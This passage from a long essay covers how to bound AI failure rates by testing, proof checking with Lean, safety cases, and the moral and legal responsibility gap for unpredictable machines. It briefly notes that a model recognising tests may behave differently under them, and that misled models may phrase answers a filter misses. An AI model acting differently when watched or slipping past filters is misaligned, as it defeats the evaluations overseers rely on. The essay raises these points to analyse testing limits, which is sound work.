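Two researchers created Vibecheck mostly by having a language model write the code, and it came second in the competition. They could not forecast that code, but the competition's organizers could still test the finished program against known answers and other verifiers. Ladner and colleagues recorded no incorrect results for it.

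Verifiers can prove useful things about networks whose outputs nobody could list in advance. An aircraft rule such as "turn if the other aircraft is close" can be written as a set of inequalities. Chatbots are harder to verify, partly because of their size and partly because nobody has defined a harmful answer that precisely.

### Estimating how often a system fails

Worden argues that without a workable theory of a network, a successful test shows only that the network passed that test. He is right that 120 successes cannot prove that his program for multiplying by table look-up is always correct. But if the tests were a random sample of the multiplications that people will ask for, we can use them to estimate a likely upper limit on the program's failure rate.

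Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which gets smaller as p gets larger. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For Worden's program, 120 clean tests give an upper bound for p of about 2.5 per cent.

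If the true failure rate were higher than the bound, a clean test would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test, so it need not be 95 per cent. Worden similarly says that nobody knows how likely the table was to be right in the first place.

For a system that people use a million times a day, the rule gives:

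| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Ten thousand tests without a failure are still consistent with up to 300 failures a day. That hardly matters if each failure is a clumsy sentence, but 10,000 tests are far too few if a failure could kill somebody.

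Testers cannot try every input either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible prompts of exactly 20 tokens. A computer that had tested a trillion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10^29 of them. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but even the meaningful ones are too numerous to test. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10^20 prompts, and testing them at a million a second would take about three million years.

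The 3/n rule does not depend on the number of possible inputs. A random sample of 10,000 prompts gives the same bound whether people could type a million different prompts or 10^100. Similarly, pollsters do not need a much larger sample for a large country than for a small one. Testers who cannot try every input therefore cannot prove that a system never fails, but they can still estimate how often it does.

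### When the tests mislead

The rule assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a developer writes 100 prompts and has a program reword each of them 100 times. This makes 10,000 tests, but if all the versions of a prompt tend to succeed or fail together, they provide little more information than 100 tests would. The upper bound on the failure rate is then closer to 3 per cent than to 0.03 per cent.

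If the person or program that marks the answers misses half of the bad ones, a clean result limits only the rate of failures that the marker would notice. The bound on all failures doubles to 6/n, or 600 a day in the example of the million uses. Developers can also spoil a test if they find a failure, correct the system for that prompt and then run the same 10,000 prompts again, because the second run is no longer a random sample of how the system behaves.

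The most serious problem arises when people use the system differently from the way the developer tested it. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 10 per cent of prompts in Welsh and to no others. If the developer draws 10,000 test prompts from a pool in which one in 100,000 is in Welsh, the test will probably contain none, and the chatbot will almost certainly pass. The company then launches it in Wales, and Welsh prompts rise to 1 per cent of the million it receives each day. It now gives 1,000 dangerous answers a day, more than three times the upper bound calculated from the test. The chatbot has not changed and the calculation was correct, but the bound holds only for the mix of prompts the developer tested.

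The developer could have prevented this by testing Welsh separately, but only if they had thought of it. People trying to misuse a chatbot will also look for cases the developer did not think of. A model that recognizes when it is being tested may also behave differently during tests.

Worden is right that a low failure rate in tests does not by itself give any reason to expect a low rate under different conditions. But he goes too far in concluding that nobody can ever extrapolate with confidence from tests of a neural network to its use. A random sample of actual use supports an estimate of the failure rate, even if nobody has a theory of the network.

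### Checking one answer

People can sometimes check a result much more easily than they could have found it. In 1876 Édouard Lucas showed that 2^67 − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is not prime, but his method did not reveal its factors. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Finding them reportedly took him three years of Sundays, but a person can multiply them by hand in less than an hour.

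This check works the same way whether the factors came from a mathematician, a neural network or a lucky guess. Nobody needs to have forecast the answer or to understand how the system found it. Even if Premise 4, that there is no shortcut to the output, is true of a program that finds factors, every one of its answers is still easy to verify.

Computers can check proofs in a similar way. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write out a proof in such detail that a small program can check every step. The computer's part of the four-colour proof was hard for people to survey, but they can read and test the small checking program and use it on any number of proofs. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an unreleased model, which had also written a Lean version of each argument. Lean lets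 authors mark an unproved step with the word "sorry", and Quartz (2026) reports that the ten proofs contained no steps marked this way.

A much larger release followed in October, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of results from an internal model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. The 722 manuscripts formed 372 families of related results. This time, only about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean versions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), which leaves mathematicians to check the rest by reading. OpenAI acknowledged that results without a Lean version could contain errors.

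Techno-Science reports that the day after OpenAI released its AI-written math manuscripts, it withdrew three because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that specialists can take months or years to review a major result. A model that produces hundreds of manuscripts at once may therefore far outpace the people checking them, unless a computer can do most of the checking.

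Even a complete Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean. For example, mathematicians don't know whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly wrote "every even number from 4 to 100" in the Lean statement, Lean would correctly accept a proof of it, but the original problem would still be unsolved. A person has to compare the formal statement with the question mathematicians meant to ask. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, but a computer cannot do all of it.

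Lean also cannot determine whether a result is new. According to Scientific American, mathematicians found that a key step in one of the August results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Lean does not check how the model reached its answer either, so readers who are certain of a theorem still have to rely on OpenAI's account of how it was found. OpenAI said that nearly every paper in the October release came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

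Many answers cannot be checked quickly. If a verifier finds an input for which a network breaks a requirement, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input, but a few runs cannot confirm a verifier's report that no such input exists. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to supply proofs of these claims, so that people could check the proof instead of trusting the verifier. A chatbot's medical advice is even harder to check, since the patient may not know for months whether it was good.

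### Actions that cannot wait

OpenAI could withdraw its three manuscripts because a faulty proof does little harm while people are checking it. But once a car has swerved onto the pavement, no one can undo the swerve. Even an easy check cannot prevent harm if it comes too late. This is the problem of speed that Wiener described.

A company can check some of a program's actions before they take effect, for example by testing its changes to software or asking an employee to approve large payments. An hour's delay may not matter for a payment, but a car has only a fraction of a second to brake. An action's effects can also depend on facts that no checker has. A computer can check that an email contains no false statements, but not whether the customer will be too upset to read it when it arrives.

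Worden proposes putting the network inside an outer system that can veto its outputs, and proving that the combination is safe. For example, a simple controller might pass on the lower of 20 kilometres an hour and the speed that a network chooses for a delivery vehicle. Anyone can then prove that the vehicle never receives an instruction to go faster than 20 kilometres an hour, even if the network has billions of parameters and nobody can predict its choices.

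The proof is easy because the requirement is modest. A vehicle can stay within a limit of twenty kilometres an hour and still cause harm, since that speed is safe on an empty road but not in a crowded playground, and the limit doesn't prevent a sudden stop on a level crossing. A controller that could recognize every harmful action would need a detailed model of the world. Worden accepts this, and says the model would have to cover people and society as well as physics. He wants programmers to build it by conventional methods so that they can prove things about it, but it is far from clear that they could write down everything it would need to include.

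### Trusting a reliable process

When people cannot prove that a system is right or check its answers, they may still have reasons to trust it. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend a view they call computational reliabilism. They accept that nobody can follow every step of a large computer simulation, but they think people are justified in believing its results if it is reliable, meaning that it tends to give true results. This view follows Alvin Goldman's theory of knowledge, which also explains why people can know things by sight without understanding how their eyes work.

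Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable, none of which requires anyone to follow the whole computation or predict its result. First, scientists can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results agree with measurements. Second, they can vary the assumptions and see whether the results stay much the same. Third, they can look at the past successes and failures of similar simulations. Fourth, they can draw on the knowledge of the experts who build and use simulations.

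Their view fits how people use many instruments, and it directly answers the claim that opacity rules out justified trust. But it only partly applies to trained models. The equations in a weather simulation come from physics, which scientists have tested independently of the program. A language model's parameters come from training, so its developers have to rely more heavily on the model's past performance. That record may also stop being relevant when they fine-tune the model, as the experiments with insecure code showed.

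Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set out a more general objection to reliabilism in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). The process behind any result belongs to many kinds at once, and these may not be equally reliable. Suppose a chatbot is right 99 per cent of the time overall, 95 per cent of the time about medicine and 70 per cent of the time about doses for small children. If a parent asks it about a small child's dose, all three figures apply to the answer. Reliabilism does not explain which one determines whether the parent should believe it.

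The parent should care most about the figure for children's doses, so a reliabilist could recommend using the narrowest group that resembles the case at hand. But narrower groups contain fewer tests. If a model passed all 10,000 of a developer's tests, but only 30 were about children's doses, the upper bound on the failure rate for those questions is about 10 per cent. The objection is therefore also a practical problem for anyone who wants to use a model's record as evidence.

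Inkeri Koskinen raises a different difficulty in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2024). On a widely held view, scientists who cannot check each other's work need to trust each other, and people can trust only someone who can answer for what they do. An AI system cannot answer for what it does, so a good record may give scientists reason to rely on it, but not the kind of trust that this view says science needs. One possible reply is that scientists can trust the people who built and tested the system, but those people would then have to explain why others should accept their judgement.

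### Safety cases

In some industries, developers have to give such an explanation in a written safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Even if a system passes 10,000 tests, its developers still have to explain why those tests resemble its intended use, what could go wrong anyway, and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

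OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) extends the idea to unreleased systems. The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before they continue any reinforcement learning (training by reward) run for their most advanced models. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

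OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Worden is stricter and thinks a safety case is valid only if engineers have tested the theory of the device on which it rests. But he accepts a theory of the whole system, including its safeguards, so a developer does not have to explain every parameter of the network.

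A case built on safeguards can still go wrong in how it combines them, even if each measurement is accurate. Suppose a model writes a dangerous answer to 1 in 1,000 prompts, and a filter misses 1 in 100 dangerous answers. A developer might multiply the two figures and claim that only 1 prompt in 100,000 will result in a dangerous answer reaching the user. This is correct if the filter is just as good at catching the answers this model actually writes. But if the prompts that mislead the model also lead it to phrase its answers in ways the filter does not recognize, the true figure could be as high as 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times the developer's estimate.

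According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. A reviewer who reads only the two measurements would have no reason to object to the figure of 1 in 100,000. But if the safety case states the assumption that connects the measurements, the reviewer, or an outside auditor where the law requires one, can ask the developer to test the model and the filter together.

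## Whether unpredictability removes moral responsibility

A system can pass its tests and safety review and still hurt someone. According to Conclusion 6 of the argument from size, the system's programmers are not accountable for the harm because they could not have predicted the output. Andreas Matthias defended this conclusion with an argument about control.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people usually divide responsibility for machines. An operating manual describes what a machine will do in normal use. Operators who know this can decide how to use it, and they accept responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a person who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is solely responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

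Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that learns. Matthias's argument runs roughly as follows:

- People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among suitable alternatives.
- The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do in a particular situation.
- They therefore do not have enough control over what it does.
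- So nobody is responsible for the harm it causes.
- Society will not give up such machines, so it faces a responsibility gap.

### Matthias's examples

In the first example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. Matthias then imagines a vehicle that steers itself and learns from pictures which ground is easy to cross. If it falls into a hole, the operator can say that they gave no command. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on pictures it took after landing.

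His second example is an elevator that learns the traffic patterns in its building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The third is a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its programmer has made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, so it more often misdiagnoses healthy people as ill. The last is a more advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO. It learns that galloping saves battery power, and it injures a child while running around the apartment.

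The first Mars accident involves no learning, yet nobody is to blame for it. Harm without a culprit is therefore nothing new, and Matthias has to show that learning machines are different. The cancer program is a poor example for this. Its programmer can't say which patients will get a false alarm, but he knows that some will, and he chose this kind of error because the other kind is more dangerous. Matthias concludes that the programmer did the best he could and that nobody can justly hold him responsible. That may be right, but it would be because he made a good choice, not because he had no control.

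### From coder to creator

Matthias thinks programmers have gradually turned from "coders" into "creators" of software organisms. With each new technique, they lose a little more control:

| Technique | What the programmer loses |
|---|---|
| Conventional program | Nothing, since the programmer writes every statement |
| Expert system, which draws conclusions from written facts and rules | Control over the order in which the program uses them |
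| Neural network | A readable record of what the program has learned |
| Reinforcement learning during use | A finished program to test, because the parameters keep changing |
| Genetic programming, in which programs evolve by variation and selection | Authorship of the code |
| Autonomous agent | The chance to notice a fault in time and step in |

Appel and Haken wrote every rule of their map-colouring program, and it still surprised them. If being unable to predict a program removed responsibility for it, many people who write conventional software would have the same excuse.

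Matthias also relies heavily on machines that keep learning after release, such as the elevator. A language model with fixed parameters does not keep learning, so its developers' only excuse is that they cannot predict what customers will type or how the model will answer a difficult prompt.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Responsibility may require knowledge, but it need not be very detailed. An owner who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground cannot predict which child it will bite, or whether it will bite anyone that day. A drug company may know that its drug damages the liver of one patient in 10,000 without knowing which one. Both know enough to take precautions. The owner can use a lead, and the company can print a warning and recommend blood tests. If they do nothing, most people will blame them for the harm.

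Matthias argues in a footnote that statistical knowledge does not help settle who is responsible. Even if 97 per cent of elevators work within 1 per cent of their best performance, he says, this is no guarantee against errors. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) makes a point that supports this view. Some learning methods come with a proof that the trained model will probably be right about nearly all inputs, but the proof puts no limit on how disastrous the rare errors will be.

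However, people can be responsible without having had a guarantee, and the drug company had none either. Suppose a manufacturer knows that its elevators occasionally leave people waiting for half an hour. It can add a rule that sends the nearest elevator to anyone who has waited five minutes. If it does not add one, it can hardly excuse itself by saying that it could not have known which passengers would miss meetings.

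Matthias could reply that some harms are of a kind nobody has thought of. Whether that is true of a particular harm depends on how one describes it. Few people would foresee that a robot dog will learn to gallop to save its battery and then knock over a child, but almost anyone could foresee that a moving robot might hit a child. The description "the robot hurts someone" is so broad that using it would make every manufacturer responsible for every accident.

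A sensible test is whether the description would have suggested a precaution. Someone who worried that a moving robot might hit a child could have limited its speed, whatever gait it learned, while a vaguer worry that it might hurt somebody somehow would not have suggested any precaution. By this test, the robot dog's makers are responsible for the child's injury if they set no speed limit. But there may be other harms that nobody could have usefully described beforehand, and Matthias's reply still holds for those.

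### Choosing to release the machine

A drunk driver may be unable to control his car by the time he hits someone. He is still to blame, because he could control whether he drank before driving. Philosophers call this reasoning "tracing" because it traces responsibility to an earlier choice. Similarly, a company may be unable to predict what its machine will do, but it controls whether to release the machine, to whom, and after how much testing.

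In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) discuss Taddeo and Blanchard's argument that people who use a machine knowing it might go wrong are responsible if it does. Taddeo and Blanchard call the decision to use it a "moral gambit". Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that travellers also know their plane might crash, but are not responsible for their own deaths if they take reasonable care and it crashes anyway.

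The objection shows that knowing about a risk is not enough for blame, but a driver is a better comparison than the traveller, because a driver, like a company with its machine, endangers other people. Every driver knows that they might kill somebody. Most people will not blame a sober, careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a van, but they will blame one who was speeding. Tracing therefore leads to blame only if there was something wrong with the earlier choice. The company might have tested too little, given no warning, or ignored a safer way to provide the same benefit.

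Matthias partly accepts this. He allows that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. The concession weakens his argument more than he suggests, because if the company should not have sold the elevator in that state, somebody is at fault, and it matters much less that nobody could have predicted the half-hour wait. His claim that society cannot do without learning machines is also more convincing for a village without a pathologist, which may have good reason to accept some false alarms, than for a robot dog that teaches itself to gallop, which no family needs.

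When a company has good reason to take a risk and takes it carefully, tracing the harm back to its decisions leaves nobody to blame. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke say that Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would treat such harm as an accident, provided that the machine's overall risk is low enough to tolerate. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reply that an employee who makes fewer mistakes than average is still responsible if he does something morally wrong. That is true of the employee because he can understand that it is wrong, but it is much less clear that a machine can do anything morally wrong.

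### Acting for reasons

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld (2022) argue in *Digital Humanism* that a machine cannot take the employee's place. In their view, people are free and responsible because they can weigh reasons and act on them. Self-learning software can be unpredictable without doing this. Their example is Agent Smith, a program in the *Matrix* films that escapes its makers' control. They consider his freedom an illusion because his unpredictability comes from randomness, not deliberation. In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, Nida-Rümelin adds that people cannot escape responsibility by delegating it to robots or self-learning software. He thinks such technology increases their responsibility by giving them more ways to act.

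*Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (Johnson, 2014) reports Thomas Hellström's suggestion that holding robots responsible could become more reasonable as they get better at learning, because they would respond to praise and blame. But Samuel's checkers program also changed its weights after poor estimates, and nobody thinks it deserved blame for losing a game. Adjusting to a signal is different from understanding that one has done wrong, so Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld seem right that existing machines cannot be responsible.

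Their argument does not yet show that a person is responsible. A storm does not act for reasons either, but that doesn't mean somebody else must answer for it. Unlike a storm, a machine is built and put to use by people, but they may have done nothing wrong in doing so.

Suppose a hospital carefully chooses and supervises a nurse, who then deliberately poisons a patient. The nurse deserves blame, and the hospital may deserve none. Now suppose the hospital chooses and tests a program just as carefully, and the program recommends a fatal dose. The hospital's position is similar, but there is no nurse to blame. People who believe in responsibility gaps point to this absence. But the nurse deserved blame for a deliberate wrong, and nobody committed one in the second case, so it is not obvious that any blame remains to be assigned.

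### Deciding who must answer

Johnson thinks whether there is a responsibility gap depends on people, not on how complex a technology is. She criticizes Matthias for writing as if technical progress inevitably led to machines that nobody controls. Researchers, funders, regulators and customers influence what engineers build. She cites a 2012 report in which the US Department of Defense suggested focusing less on robots' autonomy and more on how they could support human decisions.

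Johnson also separates two choices that Matthias treats as one: whether to use machines that nobody can understand or control, and whether to hold nobody accountable for them. She borrows the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which someone has to explain and justify their conduct to others, who can question and judge them and perhaps impose consequences. A society can require this of a robot's manufacturer, however unpredictable the robot is.

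Matthias could reply that giving someone this duty does not make it fair to blame them, and that the injustice of such blame is what worries him. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke make a similar complaint about Champagne and Tonkens's proposal that somebody in high office agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever a machine does. They call this a form of scapegoating. Matthias's reply is a good one about blame, because a city council that decides who has to explain a bridge collapse has not settled who deserves to feel guilty about it.

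People can also take moral responsibility for things they are not, strictly speaking, to blame for. In a paper on medical AI written with a colleague, Nyholm and Lang accept that systems whose workings nobody can follow create responsibility gaps, and they propose that the people involved voluntarily take on some of this responsibility. For example, a doctor who relied on a program's wrong diagnosis might apologize, help find out what happened and make sure the patient gets proper treatment, even if she had every reason to trust the program. This would help the patient a lot, but it depends on somebody volunteering.

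Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke would hold the user responsible. They argue that anyone who wants to act freely in a society must respect other people's rights and accept blame for violating them. A machine cannot do this, so it has no right of its own to act freely. It can act only under the right of the person who uses it, and that person must answer for what it does. They expect this to make users more careful and, indirectly, to push companies to make safer machines. But users usually know much less about a machine than its makers do. If it is unfair to blame programmers for what they could not have known, blaming users seems no fairer.

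### Blame, explanation and compensation

Much of this disagreement arises because people use "responsibility" to mean different things. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, which requires both that a person caused the harm and that their action was faulty. Having to explain one's conduct requires less, and the paper points out that a company officer may have to answer for a harm they did not directly cause, because of their position or because they can explain what happened. Liability to pay compensation is different again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and so overlook other useful parts of responsibility.

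Marino and Tamburrini reply to Matthias that control is not always necessary for responsibility, since people hold parents responsible for damage their children do, and factory owners for damage their workers do. One reason they give is an old principle that whoever profits from an activity should also bear its costs. But they accept that any gap that comes from a lack of control concerns moral responsibility, and they try to close it by turning to liability. Liability compensates the victim but does not answer Matthias's argument about blame.

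Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four kinds of responsibility that can go missing. Being unable to predict outputs affects them differently:

| Kind of responsibility | What is missing if there is a gap | Effect of unpredictability |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Can excuse people if nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm |
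| Moral accountability | People who can explain their conduct to those it affects | Little, since they can still explain why they used the system and how they tested it |
| Public accountability | Officials who can justify their decisions to the public | Little, since the main obstacle is being unable to explain an output |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able to carry it out | Makes the duty more demanding, since they must watch for surprises |

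Suppose a welfare office uses a model to decide claims. An official could run the model the day before and correctly predict that it will reject a certain claim. She still couldn't tell the claimant why. Better forecasts would not fix this lack of public accountability, but a better explanation might.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject the views that the problem is new and unsolvable, that it is not real, and that a new technical or legal tool will be enough to solve it. They recommend designing systems for "meaningful human control", which means that the whole arrangement of machines and people should respond to human reasons and fit people's abilities. This does not require anyone to predict every output. A company could meet part of the requirement by giving a trained person the time, information and authority to stop a system when it starts to behave strangely.

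### Whether a gap would matter

Some philosophers doubt that there is much of a responsibility gap to close. According to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, Königs (2022) argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that it is unclear when such gaps occur, if they occur at all, and why they would be morally important. They also report that Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap, because the ways people hold each other responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Sebastian Köhler, they report, compares machines to trained dogs and treats the hard cases as accidents.

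Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke complain that these writers underestimate the problem. But Königs's second point is hard to answer. If a victim receives compensation and an explanation, and the company fixes the fault, the only thing missing is a person to blame, which victims may badly want. In 2016, Danaher used the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. The desire to punish can cause trouble, for example if people turn on an innocent technician, but it does not show that somebody deserves punishment.

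Danaher went further in 2022 and argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face tragic choices, in which every option does serious wrong to somebody. Suppose two patients need a hospital's only ventilator. A doctor who must choose between them may suffer for years, even if she chooses as well as anyone could. Danaher suggests that handing such choices to machines could spare people some of this burden, but only if they accept that nobody is then responsible in the usual way.

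This argument is humane, but it applies to only a small number of cases. Even in those, someone at the hospital has to choose the program and its goals, so part of the tragic choice moves from the bedside to a committee. An elevator that leaves someone waiting involves no tragic choice, and neither do most failures of chatbots or cars. A responsibility gap for such failures would excuse makers who ought to be held responsible.

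### The computer as an excuse

Eight years before Matthias, Helen Nissenbaum worried that people were already avoiding responsibility for conventional software. In *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), she identified four barriers to accountability, which Cooper and colleagues revisit for machine learning. Many people contribute to a system, so it is hard to tell who caused a harm. Developers dismiss errors as unavoidable "bugs". People blame the computer as if it were a moral agent. Companies own software but refuse liability for it in their terms of service.

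Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* applies these barriers to a 1980s radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses, partly because of software errors. Its program did not learn, but people could still have said that the computer did it, which would have identified a cause without identifying who had made a mistake. Similarly, the claim that "the model is unpredictable" may be true, but it does not show whether the developers tested the model properly or ignored a warning.

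Ignorance excuses people only if they made a reasonable effort to find out, and developers have some control over how much they know. A company that runs 100 tests instead of 100,000 will be less able to predict how its system fails. If unpredictability were a complete excuse, the company would have a better excuse because it tested less.

Responsibility can also be hard to assign because many people contributed to a system. NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game* calls this "the problem of many hands", a phrase it traces to the political scientist Dennis Thompson. This problem is separate from unpredictability but easy to confuse with it. In the earlier example of a model and a filter, a different team might measure the failure rate of each part. Unless someone tests the two together, nobody learns that the filter misses most of the dangerous answers this model writes. The failure was predictable, but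 each team can say that its own figure was right and that it was not responsible for testing the combination.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke warn that sharing responsibility widely can leave nobody accountable because everyone is responsible. A company can reduce that risk by naming a person who must approve the combined system before release and who has the authority to delay it. Johnson says that investigators can also trace an accident back through the design, the parts, the instructions and the use, and ask each group to account for its own contribution.

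### A harm that nobody had recorded

A company trains a model to write bedtime stories and then fixes its parameters. Reviewers read 100,000 of its stories and find nothing frightening or dangerous. By the 3/n rule, probably no more than about 0.003 per cent of its stories contain anything the reviewers would have objected to. A few months after release, a six-year-old girl hears a story with an unusual, repetitive rhythm. She walks in her sleep that night, falls down the stairs and breaks her leg. Doctors establish that the rhythm caused the sleepwalking, an effect nobody had recorded before.

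Matthias would say nobody is responsible. His point about machines that change after release does not apply, because the company tested the same program that wrote the story. But he is right that nobody could have known about the danger. The company might have foreseen that a story could frighten a child, and it checked for that. Foreseeing only that a story might somehow harm a child would not have suggested any precaution against sleepwalking. Tracing responsibility back to the release does not help either. Releasing a carefully tested program was not wrong, so if blame requires a faulty action, nobody deserves it.

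Now suppose that a human author wrote the same story, word for word, and a publisher printed it. Both knew exactly what it said, and the girl still fell. Nobody would blame them, because they did not know what the story would do to children. For the same reason, nobody should blame the company. Even a perfect forecast of the model's output would not have prevented the accident, because the reviewers would have read the story and approved it.

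The company still has to answer for what it did. The parents can reasonably ask how it tested the stories, why it thought they were safe, and what it will do now, and it can answer without being able to predict a single story. It might also owe the family compensation, since it profits from the stories and can spread the cost over all its customers. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke would instead hold the parent who used the model responsible, which seems harsh, because the parent had even less chance of discovering the danger. If the family gets an explanation, money and a safer program, Königs could fairly ask what else is missing.

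Once the company learns about the accident, it knows of a kind of harm that it can test for by checking the rhythm of new stories, and it can withdraw the program in the meantime. It should also have given parents an easy way to report problems from the start, because it knew that its tests might have missed something. Suppose it hears about the girl in March, does nothing, and a boy falls down the stairs in June after a similar story. The company is to blame for the boy's fall, even though it could not have predicted which story would hurt which child.

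## Unpredictability in liability law

Even if nobody deserves blame for the girl's fall after the bedtime story, her parents could sue the company. Some liability rules would require them to show that the company was careless, and others only that its product was unsafe. A developer who could not have predicted an output has a much better defence against a claim of carelessness than against a claim that the product was unsafe.

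### Negligence

A person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused them damage as a result. Foreseeability, the test of whether a reasonable person would have anticipated a kind of harm, affects which precautions were reasonable and limits the damage the defendant has to pay for.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is careless to omit a precaution if B < PL, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a program recommends doses of a drug, and one recommendation in 50,000 causes harm costing $400,000. The expected harm is $8 per recommendation. If a pharmacist's check costs $2 and catches three quarters of the errors, it prevents $6 of expected harm, so omitting it is careless. Courts seldom do this arithmetic,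 but it shows that negligence requires a statistical prediction, an estimate of P, which the developer can make by testing.

Two older cases show how courts treat harm that happens in an unexpected way. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole open under a tent surrounded by paraffin lamps. A lamp fell into the hole while a boy was playing there, and the paraffin exploded and burned him. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the House of Lords held the Post Office liable because anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp. In the *Wagon Mound* case (1961), a ship's crew spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil later caught fire and damaged a wharf. The company operating the ship did not have to pay for the fire, because the trial judge had found that nobody could reasonably have known that this oil would burn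 on water.

A chatbot that recommends a fatal dose is like the lamp, because it is well known that chatbots sometimes get facts wrong, so the harm is foreseeable. The story that made a girl walk in her sleep is more like the oil, because that kind of harm is harder to foresee.

Woodrow Hartzog, a professor of law and computer science, applies similar reasoning to autonomous machines. In Northeastern University's *Who is at fault*, he and his colleagues identify four foreseeable points of failure in how people create, sell and use them. One is that developers may not tell buyers about the many ways the machine can fail to recognize objects. An engineer who knows that a car's cameras misread some objects can warn the buyer, even though no engineer can list them all.

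It is harder to say what reasonable care requires of people who use AI tools. Selbst (2020) points out in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that most of these tools help people make decisions rather than act autonomously. Suppose a program misses one tumour in 200. A doctor who relies on it cannot tell which scan it got wrong. She could examine every scan herself, but then the program would save her no time. If it was reasonable to rely on the program, a patient whose tumour was missed cannot win a negligence case against her. The patient would instead have to show that the developer was careless or that the hospital should not have bought the program.

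### Bathaee's argument about intent and causation

Some legal tests depend on what a person intended, which is harder to establish than carelessness. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that these tests will rarely work for opaque AI systems. Lawyers can look for evidence of intent by questioning a person and reading her emails, but they cannot question a neural network. Its developers' emails may not help either, because they may not have foreseen what it would do.

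Bathaee describes three kinds of intent test. The first concerns whether someone intended a particular result. In American law, for example, a claim of market manipulation can require proof that someone meant to influence prices. Suppose a trading program learns that it can move the price in its favour by placing large orders and then cancelling them. If its owner asked only for profit and never thought of this, it is hard to find anyone who intended to manipulate the market. The second concerns the reasons for a decision, which may be impossible to extract from a neural network. The third determines whether a case can go ahead. Some constitutional discrimination claims, for example, require evidence that an official meant to discriminate.

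Bathaee makes a similar argument about causation. Courts generally hold people liable only for harm that was a reasonably foreseeable result of what they did. If developers cannot foresee how a system will solve a problem, he thinks this test may be impossible to satisfy. The legal scholar Pinchas Huberman likewise warns that the harm a learning machine causes may be impossible to trace to anything its designers or users did wrong.

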